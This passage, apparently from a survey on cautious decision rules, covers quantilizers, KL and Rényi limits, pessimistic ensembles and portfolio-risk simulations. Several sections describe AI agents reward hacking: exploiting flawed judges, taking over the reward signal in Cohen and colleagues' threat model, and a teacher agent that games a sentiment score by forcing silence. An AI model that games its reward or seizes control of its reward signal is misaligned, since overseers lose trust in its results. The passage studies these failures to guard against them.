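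Carey's experiments used human demonstrations, so the base distribution had to be learned. The tasks were driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and video pinball. In each, the agent received a misleading reward, such as a reward for leaning forward instead of hopping. Agents that maximized this reward did poorly on the true reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them.

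Quantilizers compared less well with plain imitation. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with a larger q did about as well. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied, because its hidden reward could never be positive. Carey's abstract is therefore more positive than the results, since it reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. Small samples may partly explain the weaker results. There were 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% contained about four, compared with about 38 in the hopping task.

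Best-of-N sampling is similar. The agent draws N outputs from the base distribution and uses the one with the highest score. An output can be chosen only if it is drawn, so it is at most N times as likely as under the base distribution, and N replaces 1/q in the guarantee. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward while the measured score keeps rising. In models that control robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that selection increasingly favours candidates with overestimated scores as N grows. Both papers consider spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates, as a quantilizer does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which tested up to 512 samples, found that a pessimistic penalty on the scores held up better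 than softened selection alone.

Checking scores on typical outputs may miss errors on rare ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers an automated judge that is accurate on most of the base model's outputs but overrates a few rare ones. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with expert labels on ordinary samples did not stop the trained model from exploiting it. Labels on samples from a distribution designed for this purpose reduced the exploitation.

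### KL limits and extreme reward errors

Developers of language models often use a KL penalty or limit instead of a quantilizer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements, then train the language model to score highly on it while penalizing KL divergence from the model they started from. The unit of divergence is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

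A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from its base of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats is a much weaker safeguard than the quantilizer, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become, so a large increase for a rare action adds little to the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) connect the two approaches through a family of measures called Rényi divergences in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of the average increase, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest increase, which is what a quantilizer limits.

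The table gives the highest probability of catastrophe that each kind of limit permits at 4.6 nats, for the two base distributions in the earlier example.

| Limit of 4.6 nats on | Base probability 0.000001 | Base probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Largest increase (quantilizer) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The error in the base distribution multiplies the permitted probability of catastrophe by 100 for the quantilizer and by only 1.5 for the KL limit. The KL limit is less sensitive only because it permits a catastrophe with probability above one third even when the base is correct, and the quantilizer is much safer even with the wrong base.

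KL limits can also fail because of errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true utility plus an error, and calls the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability exp(−√t) under the base distribution. An agent that produces errors above t with probability 10/t adds at least 10 to its average reward. This requires a KL divergence of about 0.09 nats when t is 10,000 and only 0.01 nats when t is a million. The agent can therefore reach any average reward with almost no divergence from the base, while being no more useful.

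With light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, the required divergence grows with t, so the trick doesn't work. If the errors are also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit.

Higher-order limits prevent this, because at order 2 the same two policies would have divergences of about 86 and 977 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that Rényi limits keep the average reward finite for errors with tails of this kind. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks that insert high-scoring tokens, higher orders kept the measured reward closer to the true reward than KL did.

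A quantilizer's guarantee still holds under heavy-tailed errors, but its selection may not increase true utility. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that keeps only outputs with a reward above some threshold, which is essentially what a quantilizer does. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of true utility, average true utility falls back to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises, because the highest rewards come almost entirely from errors.

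The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. Using the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Future reward models may behave differently, and the favourable result requires errors to be independent of true utility, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. One can also make the reward itself pessimistic. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives several rules for combining an ensemble of reward models, including the average and the worst case, from the formula −t log E[exp(−u/t)], which is also the formula for Hansen and Sargent's rule.

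### Optimizing against an imitator

The base model of a language-model agent is itself a prediction of what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ask whether an agent that stays close to this prediction also stays close to what people would actually write. It may not, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted demonstrator never takes a certain action, the imitator gives it a probability of 0.005, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is about 0.005 nats and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

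Training on demonstrations keeps the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator small, but safety requires a small divergence of the agent from the demonstrator. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that one can calculate only the first from demonstrations, because the second requires the demonstrator's probabilities. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies learning in the second direction. Its analysis assumes that paths with a very large divergence contribute little to the average, but rare, extreme departures are the main worry here.

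Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator. It gives each model a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler models start with more weight, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The proof has four steps:

1. Take an event that has never happened in the record and is simple to describe, such as the arrival of a certain date.
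2. For each model of the demonstrator, construct a second model that makes the same predictions until the event and then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. The extra instructions take Δ bits, enough to describe the reward function, the event, a target level of reward and a search for a policy that reaches it.
3. The second model has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the first. The event has never happened, so both have predicted the record equally well, and the data can't change the ratio.
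4. After the event, the imitator therefore still gives the high-reward policy at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability. An agent can follow that policy from then on at a total cost of at most about Δ bits.

If Δ is 20 bits, the agent needs about 14 nats only once, however long it continues. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data only means that the simplest event still to come takes longer to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A quantilizer over complete policies would be safer in this example, since with q = 0.01 it would select the policy with a probability of at most about 0.0001. But it would give no protection if Δ were below 7 bits.

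The theorem shows that such a policy exists, which is alarming only if nearly maximal reward means bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues assume it does, reasoning that a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal. They acknowledge that the imitator is unrealistic. The size of a safe KL budget also depends on Δ, and it is unclear how large Δ would be for a real model.

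Other limits would not necessarily help. For example, under a limit on total variation distance, an agent's best response is to raise the probability of only the actions that maximize the flawed reward, even if the base distribution is exactly right.

### The teacher and the student

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder form of the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher talking to a student and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base policy for the teacher. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The agent was designed so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

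With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, with a score of 0.5, and mutual silence took very few nats to maintain once it had started. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not force the silence, but it still used most of its budget trying and partly succeeded.

GPT-3.5-turbo then judged pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the agent with more freedom to optimize won.

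| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. They conclude that the agent moved further from human behaviour than its divergence from Mixtral suggests. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how often such conversations occur in the training data.

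In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the budget per token was smaller. Total divergence is therefore a better guide to how far behaviour can change than divergence per token, which developers often limit instead.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can move an imitator into a simple pattern by incurring a one-time penalty. It does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple. It also used only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to get much reward.

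### Taking the minimum over plausible imitators

The proposed remedy applies worst-case reasoning to the base distribution. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, rather than averaging over the models. If three equally plausible models give an action probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the imitator gives it 0, whereas averaging would give 0.0037.

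If the true model is in the set, the minimum probability across the set is never higher than the demonstrator's real probability. The agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The imitator assigns zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take, so an agent with a finite limit on its divergence can't take that action. The same inequality would restore a quantilizer's 1/q bound.

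The minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, so the imitator asks a human for help the rest of the time. If the models disagree enough, every action could have a minimum of zero, and the imitator could do nothing without help. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 would weaken the guarantee. If they added up to 0.2, for example, rescaling would make every action five times as likely.

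Earlier work by Cohen and others shows that requests for help become rare in the long run, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But the set of models has to be large enough to include the true one. The rule for choosing the set's size depends on the prior weight of the true model, which nobody knows, and a more cautious setting leads to more disagreement and more requests.

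Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant models. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people.

### An overconfident base distribution

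A learned base can also give useful actions too little probability. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn by trial and error while a KL penalty keeps them close to a model of an expert. The model predicts a normal distribution over actions in each state. Its predictions are poor in states the expert never visited, but its variance there shrinks almost to zero instead of growing.

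The KL penalty includes the squared difference between the agent's average action and the model's, divided by twice the model's variance. If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 when the model's standard deviation is 0.1, and 1,250 when it is 0.01. When the standard deviation is this small, the penalty can outweigh the reward and pull the agent towards the model's average action, even if that average is a poor estimate.

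Rudner and colleagues trained agents to open a door with a simulated robot hand, using 25 expert demonstrations. They gave every base model the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and changed only the variance. Agents succeeded at most 20% of the time, and later got worse, when the variances came from standard neural-network methods, including ensembles. They succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the variances came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. Requiring a minimum variance did not solve the problem, since the neural-network variances already had a minimum of about 0.01.

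The Gaussian process helps because it leaves the agent free to explore situations the demonstrations don't cover. In these tasks the reward was correct, so this freedom let the agent find better actions. Cohen and colleagues' agent has a flawed reward and uses the same freedom to exploit the flaws, which is why their remedy removes probability in unfamiliar situations instead of spreading it out.

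## Simulations in which the true distribution is known

Cohen and colleagues could compare their agent with Mixtral but not with real teachers, because nobody knows the true distribution of classroom conversations. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true distribution, draws a sample from it and applies a decision rule to the sample alone. Because the researcher knows which choice is best under the true distribution, the shortfall from that choice is the exact loss caused by the estimation error. Applying two rules to the same samples gives an amplification factor for realized losses.

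Much of this work concerns investment portfolios, where there are many options and few observations of each. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) quotes a 1989 description of standard portfolio selection as an "error-maximiser".

### Minimizing variance and minimizing the worst loss

Kondor, Pafka and Nagy, in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, simulated N assets with T past returns on each. The returns were independent and normally distributed, with a known mean of zero and the same variance. The investor divides a sum of money among the assets and may sell any of them short without limit, which means borrowing an asset and selling it to buy others. Since the assets are identical, the best portfolio holds equal amounts of each, whether the investor wants the lowest variance or the smallest losses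 in bad months. Any difference between the rules' results therefore comes from estimation errors, not from their different goals.

An investor who minimizes the variance in the sample follows the plug-in rule for a utility that falls with the square of the return. Minimizing the worst observed loss is maximin, with the T past periods as the list of scenarios. Kondor and colleagues measured the cost of error by dividing the true standard deviation of the chosen portfolio by that of the best one. For the variance rule and large samples, this ratio averages

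1 / √(1 − N/T).

With three observations per asset (N/T = 1/3), the investor bears about 22% more risk than the minimum. At N/T = 0.9 the risk is more than three times the minimum, and it grows without limit as N/T approaches 1. When there are fewer observations than assets, some portfolios have zero variance in the sample, so the investor cannot identify a single best one from the data.

The portfolio can be far from the best one even when the extra risk is modest. With 100 assets and 500 observations, the extra risk is 12%, but a typical holding differs from its correct size by half. If the investor recalculates the portfolio every period from the latest 500 observations, the holdings drift slowly, which can look like a real trend even though the correct holdings never change.

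The investor who minimizes the worst observed loss does worse at every ratio of assets to observations, and the rule breaks down at N/T = 1/2 instead of 1. Kondor and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the rule discards most of the data. The investor chooses N − 1 holdings freely (the last follows from the total), so by Anderson and Zachary's result about scenarios, at most N periods determine the answer. With 10 assets and 500 observations, small changes to the returns in the other 490 periods would have no effect.

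The second reason is geometric. Portfolios with the same variance form a smooth ellipsoid, while those with the same worst observed loss form a surface with flat faces and corners. The solution usually lies at a corner, and a slightly different sample can make it jump to another. Kondor and colleagues also tested mean absolute deviation, the average size of the returns regardless of sign. This measure also produces corners, but it uses all the data. It was noisier than variance but broke down at the same point, N/T = 1. The corners therefore add noise, but they do not explain why minimizing the worst loss breaks down at a lower N/T.

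### Samples with no best portfolio

Minimizing the worst loss can fail to identify a best portfolio even when there are more than twice as many observations as assets. To see how this failure arises, suppose asset A returned 3% and 1% in the only two months on record, and asset B returned 2% and −1%. An investor who sold B short and bought A with the proceeds would have gained in both months. Doubling the position doubles both gains, so the worst observed result improves without limit and no portfolio is best. A may have beaten B only by luck, and may not do so the next month.

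For normal returns, Kondor and colleagues found the probability that a best portfolio exists:

p = (1/2)ᵀ⁻¹ × Σ C(T − 1, k), summed from k = N − 1 to T − 1,

where C(T − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T − 1. This is also the probability of getting at least N − 1 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For three assets and six observations, it is (10 + 10 + 5 + 1)/32 = 0.8125, so nearly one sample in five has no solution. The change is much sharper in large portfolios. With 100 assets, a solution exists about 9% of the time with 180 observations and 93% of the time with 220.

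Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that this problem affects every coherent risk measure. A measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- A portfolio that never loses money has a risk of zero or less.
- The risk of two portfolios together is at most the sum of their risks.
- Doubling a portfolio doubles its risk.
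- Adding a sure gain lowers the risk by the amount of the gain.

Suppose that portfolio u did better than portfolio v by at least g in every observed period. Buying u and selling v short then gained at least g every time, so by the first and last conditions the risk of this trade is at most −g. By the other two conditions, adding the trade a times to any portfolio lowers its risk by at least a × g. Since a can be as large as the investor likes, no portfolio has the lowest risk.

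On a finite sample, the coherent measures are the same as worst-case expected losses over sets of probability distributions. The theorem therefore applies to maximin expected utility when the ambiguity set only changes the probabilities of the observed periods. Like the plant operator with no recorded accidents, this investor has no protection against events missing from the record, in this case a month in which B does better than A.

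But the theorem also applies to an investor who maximizes the average observed return, which is the case where the set contains only one distribution, so it is not an argument against caution in itself. Variance and mean absolute deviation avoid the problem because they also count large gains as risk, and so cannot fall below zero. *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (Kondor, 2014) attributes the problem to measures that count only losses, and suggests that investors should perhaps worry about large gains as well.

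### Averages over the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk, which this literature often calls expected shortfall, averages the worst fraction α of losses. In the simulations by Kondor and colleagues, its error fell at first as α grew, then rose until the rule broke down, even though a larger α uses more of the data. The ratio N/T at which the rule breaks down also falls, from 1/2 when only the worst period counts, towards zero as α approaches 1.

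Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, attribute this to the false opportunities for riskless profit. A larger α brings ordinary and good periods into the average, which makes it easier to find a portfolio that seems to make money even in its "worst" cases. At α = 1, the investor maximizes the average observed return. In a finite sample, one asset always has a higher average return than another, so with unlimited short selling this plug-in rule never has a solution. A cautious rule gives more stable choices than the plug-in rule, but it does worse than minimizing variance, which ignores differences in average returns.

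Caccioli and colleagues also calculated how much data conditional value-at-risk needs. They used a method from statistical physics and checked it with simulations. The table compares their results for α = 0.025, the level used in banking regulation, with the formula for minimum variance. In the last column, the investor knows that returns are normal and estimates only their means, variances and correlations.

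| Extra risk with 100 assets | Observations needed: minimum variance | Conditional value-at-risk | Conditional value-at-risk, fitted normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,080 | 7,200 | 1,270 |
| 10% | 580 | 3,500 | 680 |
| 25% | 280 | 1,200 | 330 |
| 50% | 180 | 500 | 210 |

With 3,500 daily observations, or about 14 years of data, minimizing conditional value-at-risk leads to 10% more risk than necessary, and minimizing variance leads to about 1.5% more. The amplification factor is therefore about 7. With 500 observations, it is about 4. Most of the amplification comes from estimating the worst cases directly from the few that occurred. If an investor instead fits a normal distribution to all the data and then minimizes conditional value-at-risk, the factor is only about 1.2 (last column).

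But such an investor has to be right about the shape of the distribution, and people use conditional value-at-risk mainly because they doubt that returns are normal. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, therefore also tested it on returns with heavier losses. They based the normal returns on the records of five stock indices from 1984 to 2009. In two other versions, all five assets crashed together in 5% of months. The size of the crash followed an exponential distribution in one version and a power law, which makes extreme crashes more likely, in the other. They ran 50 simulations for each length of record. The table shows the range of average losses in the worst months, as a percentage of the money invested.

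| Returns | Months of data | Minimum variance: true value | Minimum conditional value-at-risk: true value | The same portfolio: estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 4.7–5.6 | 4.7–7.2 | 1.7–3.8 |
| Normal | 200 | 4.6–4.8 | 4.7–6.6 | 3.1–4.9 |
| Exponential crashes | 50 | 23.0–23.9 | 22.0–111.2 | 1.9–47.1 |
| Exponential crashes | 200 | 23.3–23.7 | 22.0–42.6 | 10.2–47.4 |
| Power-law crashes | 50 | 9.9–21.5 | 10.4–27.6 | 2.6–6.9 |
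| Power-law crashes | 200 | 9.7–17.6 | 10.1–14.0 | 4.8–8.4 |

With 50 months of normal returns, the cautious investor's portfolio lost up to 7.2% in its worst months, although no estimate was above 3.8%. The rule was far more dangerous when returns included exponential crashes. Short selling made it possible to lose more than the whole investment, and one portfolio had a true loss of 111% in its worst months. Minimizing variance gave nearly the same result every time, even though variance isn't what this investor cares about.

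The power-law results partly support the cautious rule. With 200 months of data, its worst result was 14.0%, compared with 17.6% for minimum variance, and with 400 months the gap was wider. Lim and colleagues give these cases little weight because investors rarely use data more than five years old. That is a reasonable practical point about monthly data, but the ranking of the rules still depends on the amount of data.

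The difference between the rules also almost disappears when the investor has a target return and must estimate each asset's average return. With 50 months of normal returns and a target of 0.4% a month, the highest true loss was 22.1% under minimum variance and 21.5% under minimum conditional value-at-risk. When the investor knew the true averages, these figures fell to 6.9% and 9.4%. Estimating the averages is the harder problem, and errors in them increase losses so much that they hide the amplification caused by the choice of risk measure.

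### Constraints and added robustness

Few real investors can sell short without limit. A ban on short selling guarantees that a best portfolio exists and that its risk is finite, but Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that it only hides the instability. If one asset did better than the others in every period, the investor puts as much money as possible into it, and another sample would favour another asset. They consider this worse in one way, because a portfolio at the edge of the permitted range is harder to notice than an infinite one. The risk, though finite, can also be large. With 100 identical assets, an investor who puts everything into one bears 10 times the minimum risk.

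A constraint can still reduce the harm without making the choice stable. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes a proof by Jagannathan and Ma that banning short sales in a minimum-variance portfolio has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated covariances. The investor would otherwise sell short the assets with high estimated covariances, and some of those estimates are high by chance. The constraint can therefore improve results even when the truly best portfolio includes short sales.

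Another remedy, proposed in *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization* (Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda, 2013), is to assume that the estimates contain errors within some range and minimize the risk for the worst of those errors. This is equivalent to minimizing the estimated risk plus a penalty. A simplified version that explains returns by a few common factors had lower conditional value-at-risk and required less trading than the ordinary method.

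The extra caution helps because it allows for returns that are not in the record. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* also reports a result by Pflug and colleagues about ambiguity sets that contain every distribution within a certain distance of the sample, where distance depends on how far returns would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. As the permitted distance grows, the worst-case portfolio approaches equal holdings of every asset, which do not depend on the data. In the simulations with identical assets, equal holdings are the best portfolio, so an extremely cautious investor using these sets would make no error. This makes the simulations too favourable a test of extreme caution, but the same source cites a comparison on real data in which none of 14 optimizing methods consistently beat equal holdings.

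The other main limitation of these studies is their use of normal returns. Kondor and colleagues acknowledge that variance is almost bound to be the measure least affected by noise when returns are normal. They expected errors to be larger in real markets, and Caccioli and colleagues did find larger errors when they simulated returns with heavier tails. But the power-law results show that heavy tails can harm the variance rule too, so larger errors overall don't imply a higher amplification factor.

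### When to replace a bus engine

The portfolio simulations test cautious rules against sampling noise. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) also tests them against a true distribution that differs from the estimate in the direction the rules guard against. In its model, a maintenance manager decides each month whether to service a bus, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or to replace the engine, which costs more but resets the mileage to zero. The manager has to estimate how far the bus will travel in a month, using 4,292 monthly records of 37 real buses.

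The robust manager follows maximin expected utility with a limit on KL divergence. The limit depends on how confident the manager wants to be that the ambiguity set includes the true distribution. Blesch and Eisenhauer calculate the limit as if the manager had 55 observations at each mileage level, which gives about 0.013 for 50% confidence and 0.054 for 95%. The 95% set allows the probability of very heavy use to rise from 1.2% to about 2.5%.

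The cautious manager replaces engines later. For a bus with 75,000 miles, the probability of choosing service over replacement is 25% under the plug-in rule, 33% under the 50% rule and 43% under the 95% rule. The cost of service depends on the mileage at the start of the month, so a new engine loses its advantage sooner if the bus is about to travel a long way.

Blesch and Eisenhauer then simulated 1,000 buses for 100,000 months, varying how far the true distribution was from the estimate. They measured this distance by the confidence level of the smallest set whose worst case is the true distribution. The 50% rule started to beat the plug-in rule at a distance of about 0.2, and the 95% rule at about 0.5. When the true distribution was the worst case in the 95% set, the plug-in manager did about 14% worse than expected.

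The treatment example explains these points quite well. In that example, a margin reduced the average loss only if the bias was more than half the margin. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in probabilities, so halving the change cuts the divergence to about a quarter. A quarter of the limit corresponds to a distance of 0.16 for the 50% rule and 0.53 for the 95% rule.

Below these points, the plug-in rule did better. If losses grow with the square of the error, as they did in the treatment example, a robust rule adds about as much loss when the estimate is exactly right as it prevents when the worst case it assumes is true. With a correct estimate, the 95% rule would add about four times as much loss as the 50% rule.

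This comparison favours the robust rules because the true distribution moves only in the direction they guard against. In a second test, Blesch and Eisenhauer spread the true distributions evenly over all the possibilities and drew 100 samples of 55 observations from each. A confidence level of 36% gave the best result under the least favourable distribution, 10% gave the smallest maximum regret, and zero, which is the plug-in rule, gave the best average result.

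All three levels are far below the usual 95%, which supports the objection by Gotoh, Kim and Lim that such levels have no connection with good decisions. One reason may be specific to this method: the robust rule assumes that the worst case can differ at every mileage level, while in the simulation one distribution applied to all of them, so the rule was more pessimistic than its confidence level suggests. A very large set can also be unnecessary even in the worst case. If buses traveled the maximum distance every month, the plug-in manager would see this in the records and choose correctly.

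*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) finds a similar pattern. In its simulations, a program predicts costs with a linear model and uses the predictions to make decisions. When the true relationship was linear, a program trained specifically to make robust decisions did about as well as the closest alternatives. It did better when the relationship was nonlinear, and its advantage grew as the linear model became less accurate. One alternative, which made robust decisions from predictions learned in the ordinary way, made worse decisions even though it predicted costs more accurately.

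Caution can also slow learning when the data are more reliable than the learner prepared for. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) analyses a minimax-regret learner who receives signals of unknown reliability and prepares for signals that are barely better than coin tosses. If the signals are reliable, the learner still finds the truth, but needs far more observations than someone who knows how reliable they are.

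The main benefit of a cautious rule can be missed by looking only at typical samples. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) compares a plug-in and a cautious rule for setting economic policy from estimates of its effects. The cautious rule had the smaller loss in 49.8% of the simulated samples, and the median difference in loss was essentially zero. But in the worst 1% of samples, the plug-in rule's extra loss could be several times the loss from doing nothing. In those samples the estimated effect of the policy was small, so the plug-in rule prescribed a very large intervention.

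## Experiments with agents trained to be pessimistic

In the bus example, the manager could calculate the size of the ambiguity set from the number of recorded months. No comparable formula exists for neural networks, so researchers usually train several networks for the same task and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. A pessimistic agent then maximizes either the average prediction minus a multiple of the spread, or the lowest prediction. Such agents have done better than less cautious ones in some tests and worse in others, depending largely on what the data contain and on whether the networks make the same mistakes.

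### Disagreement and error

The networks in an ensemble usually have the same design and learn from the same data, but they start from different random weights. Training brings their predictions together where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce the predictions still depend on the starting weights, so they tend to spread out.

The spread reveals only the errors that differ between networks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show this for AI judges that score the same answers. Let each judge's error be c + u, where c is the same for all the judges and u is independent for each. With J judges,

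variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The disagreement does not depend on c. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover c. If every judge overrates an answer by 0.4, the scores are the same as if the answer were 0.4 better.

Action C from the earlier example, with an estimated value of 0.80 and a true value of 0.40, shows how this can affect a penalty. Suppose five networks estimate C's value at 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.016. If A's penalty stays at 0.05, the agent would have to subtract more than nine standard deviations from C's estimate before it picked A.

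Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the disagreement among their members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%, even if the predictions are normally distributed. These errors differ between actions. In the example with 100 actions, uneven errors of this kind in the penalties made a pessimistic learner do worse than the plug-in rule.

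### When a shared penalty becomes a bonus

In decisions over many steps, a network's training target for an action is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. By 2022 many methods applied the penalty to this target and trained every network in the ensemble on the same result. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this can make the final estimate too high.

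Pessimistic training can raise a network's value estimates because of the way networks extrapolate. Suppose a network predicts the value at point 3 by extending a straight line through the values at points 1 and 2. The prediction is twice the value at point 2 minus the value at point 1, so lowering the value at point 1 raises it. If a penalty lowers the training target at point 1 by 0.9, and the penalty at point 3 is 0.5, the estimate at point 3 ends up 0.4 higher than it would be without pessimism.

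In general, let d stand for the differences between networks that come from their starting weights, with one entry for each recorded step. Let the matrix S describe how a change in value at one step affects the estimates at the others. Writing sd for the standard deviation across networks, the total penalty is

S × sd(d) with shared targets,

sd(S × d) with independent targets.

Some entries of S can be negative, so the shared penalty can become a bonus. With independent targets, each network learns from its own unpenalized predictions, and the agent measures the spread only at the end. This penalty cannot become a bonus because a standard deviation is never negative. The proof covers infinitely wide networks, and the same formulas hold for linear models.

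Ghasemipour and colleagues checked how easily the problem arises by generating 1,000 small random problems with linear models. They excluded those in which the estimates might diverge, and in 221 of the rest at least one action received a bonus. They don't report how many they excluded, so we only know that at least 22% of the remaining problems had a bonus. These problems were artificial, and a bonus for one action doesn't necessarily change what an agent does.

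The effect on trained agents was nevertheless large. Their remedy, MSG, uses independent targets and differs from the versions with shared targets by two lines of code. They tested it on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. In its hardest mazes, a four-legged robot has to reach a distant corner using recordings of robots that took other paths. MSG with 64 networks scored 73 and 71 on the two datasets from the largest maze, where 100 means always reaching the goal. The best earlier method they cite scored 40 and 48. Agents with shared targets failed the maze tasks completely.

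On D4RL's simpler walking and running tasks, using the lowest of four shared predictions worked as well as MSG. When Ghasemipour and colleagues increased the ensemble to 64 networks, this method did much worse on 7 of the 12 datasets, while MSG's results did not change. Adding networks usually makes the minimum more pessimistic, so good results with four networks did not guarantee good results with more.

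MSG's settings suggest that the networks' disagreement understated their error. In the mazes, the agent subtracted four or eight standard deviations. If errors were normally distributed and the spread were accurate, an overestimate of more than four standard deviations would occur about once in 30,000 cases. When the recordings contain only expert behaviour, the networks have no examples of bad actions to learn from, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a second penalty that lowers the value of the agent's preferred actions relative to the recorded ones. Ensembles whose networks share most of their weights need less computation, but they were unreliable in the mazes.

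### Agents that keep learning after training

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether an agent needs a penalty at all. Their simplest example has two slot machines, or "arms". The first pays 1 with probability 0.5. The recorded data contains only plays of the first arm, and the agent will get 100 plays of its own. In an ensemble trained on this data, the models disagree roughly ten times as much about the second arm as about the first. With a large enough penalty, the agent therefore plays the first arm every time, even if the second would pay on every play.

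Their alternative treats each network as a possible world and trains the agent to do well on average across all of them. The agent remembers its own results, so it can try the unseen arm and switch back if that arm pays badly. For example, suppose the agent plays the unseen arm ten times and keeps it only if it pays more than five times. The agent earns about 46 in total if the arm pays 10% of the time and about 90 if it pays 90% of the time, compared with 50 for an agent that never tries it.

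A pessimistic agent gives up this gain because it treats the decision as final. The decision is final for a plant operator who cannot survive one accident, so trying the unknown option may be worth nothing to that operator. The Bayesian agent also depends on an estimate that the data cannot support. Nobody has played the second arm, so the networks' range of predictions for it comes from their design and random starting weights. If those predictions were all too low, the agent might never try the arm, and if they were all too high, it would spend longer on a bad one.

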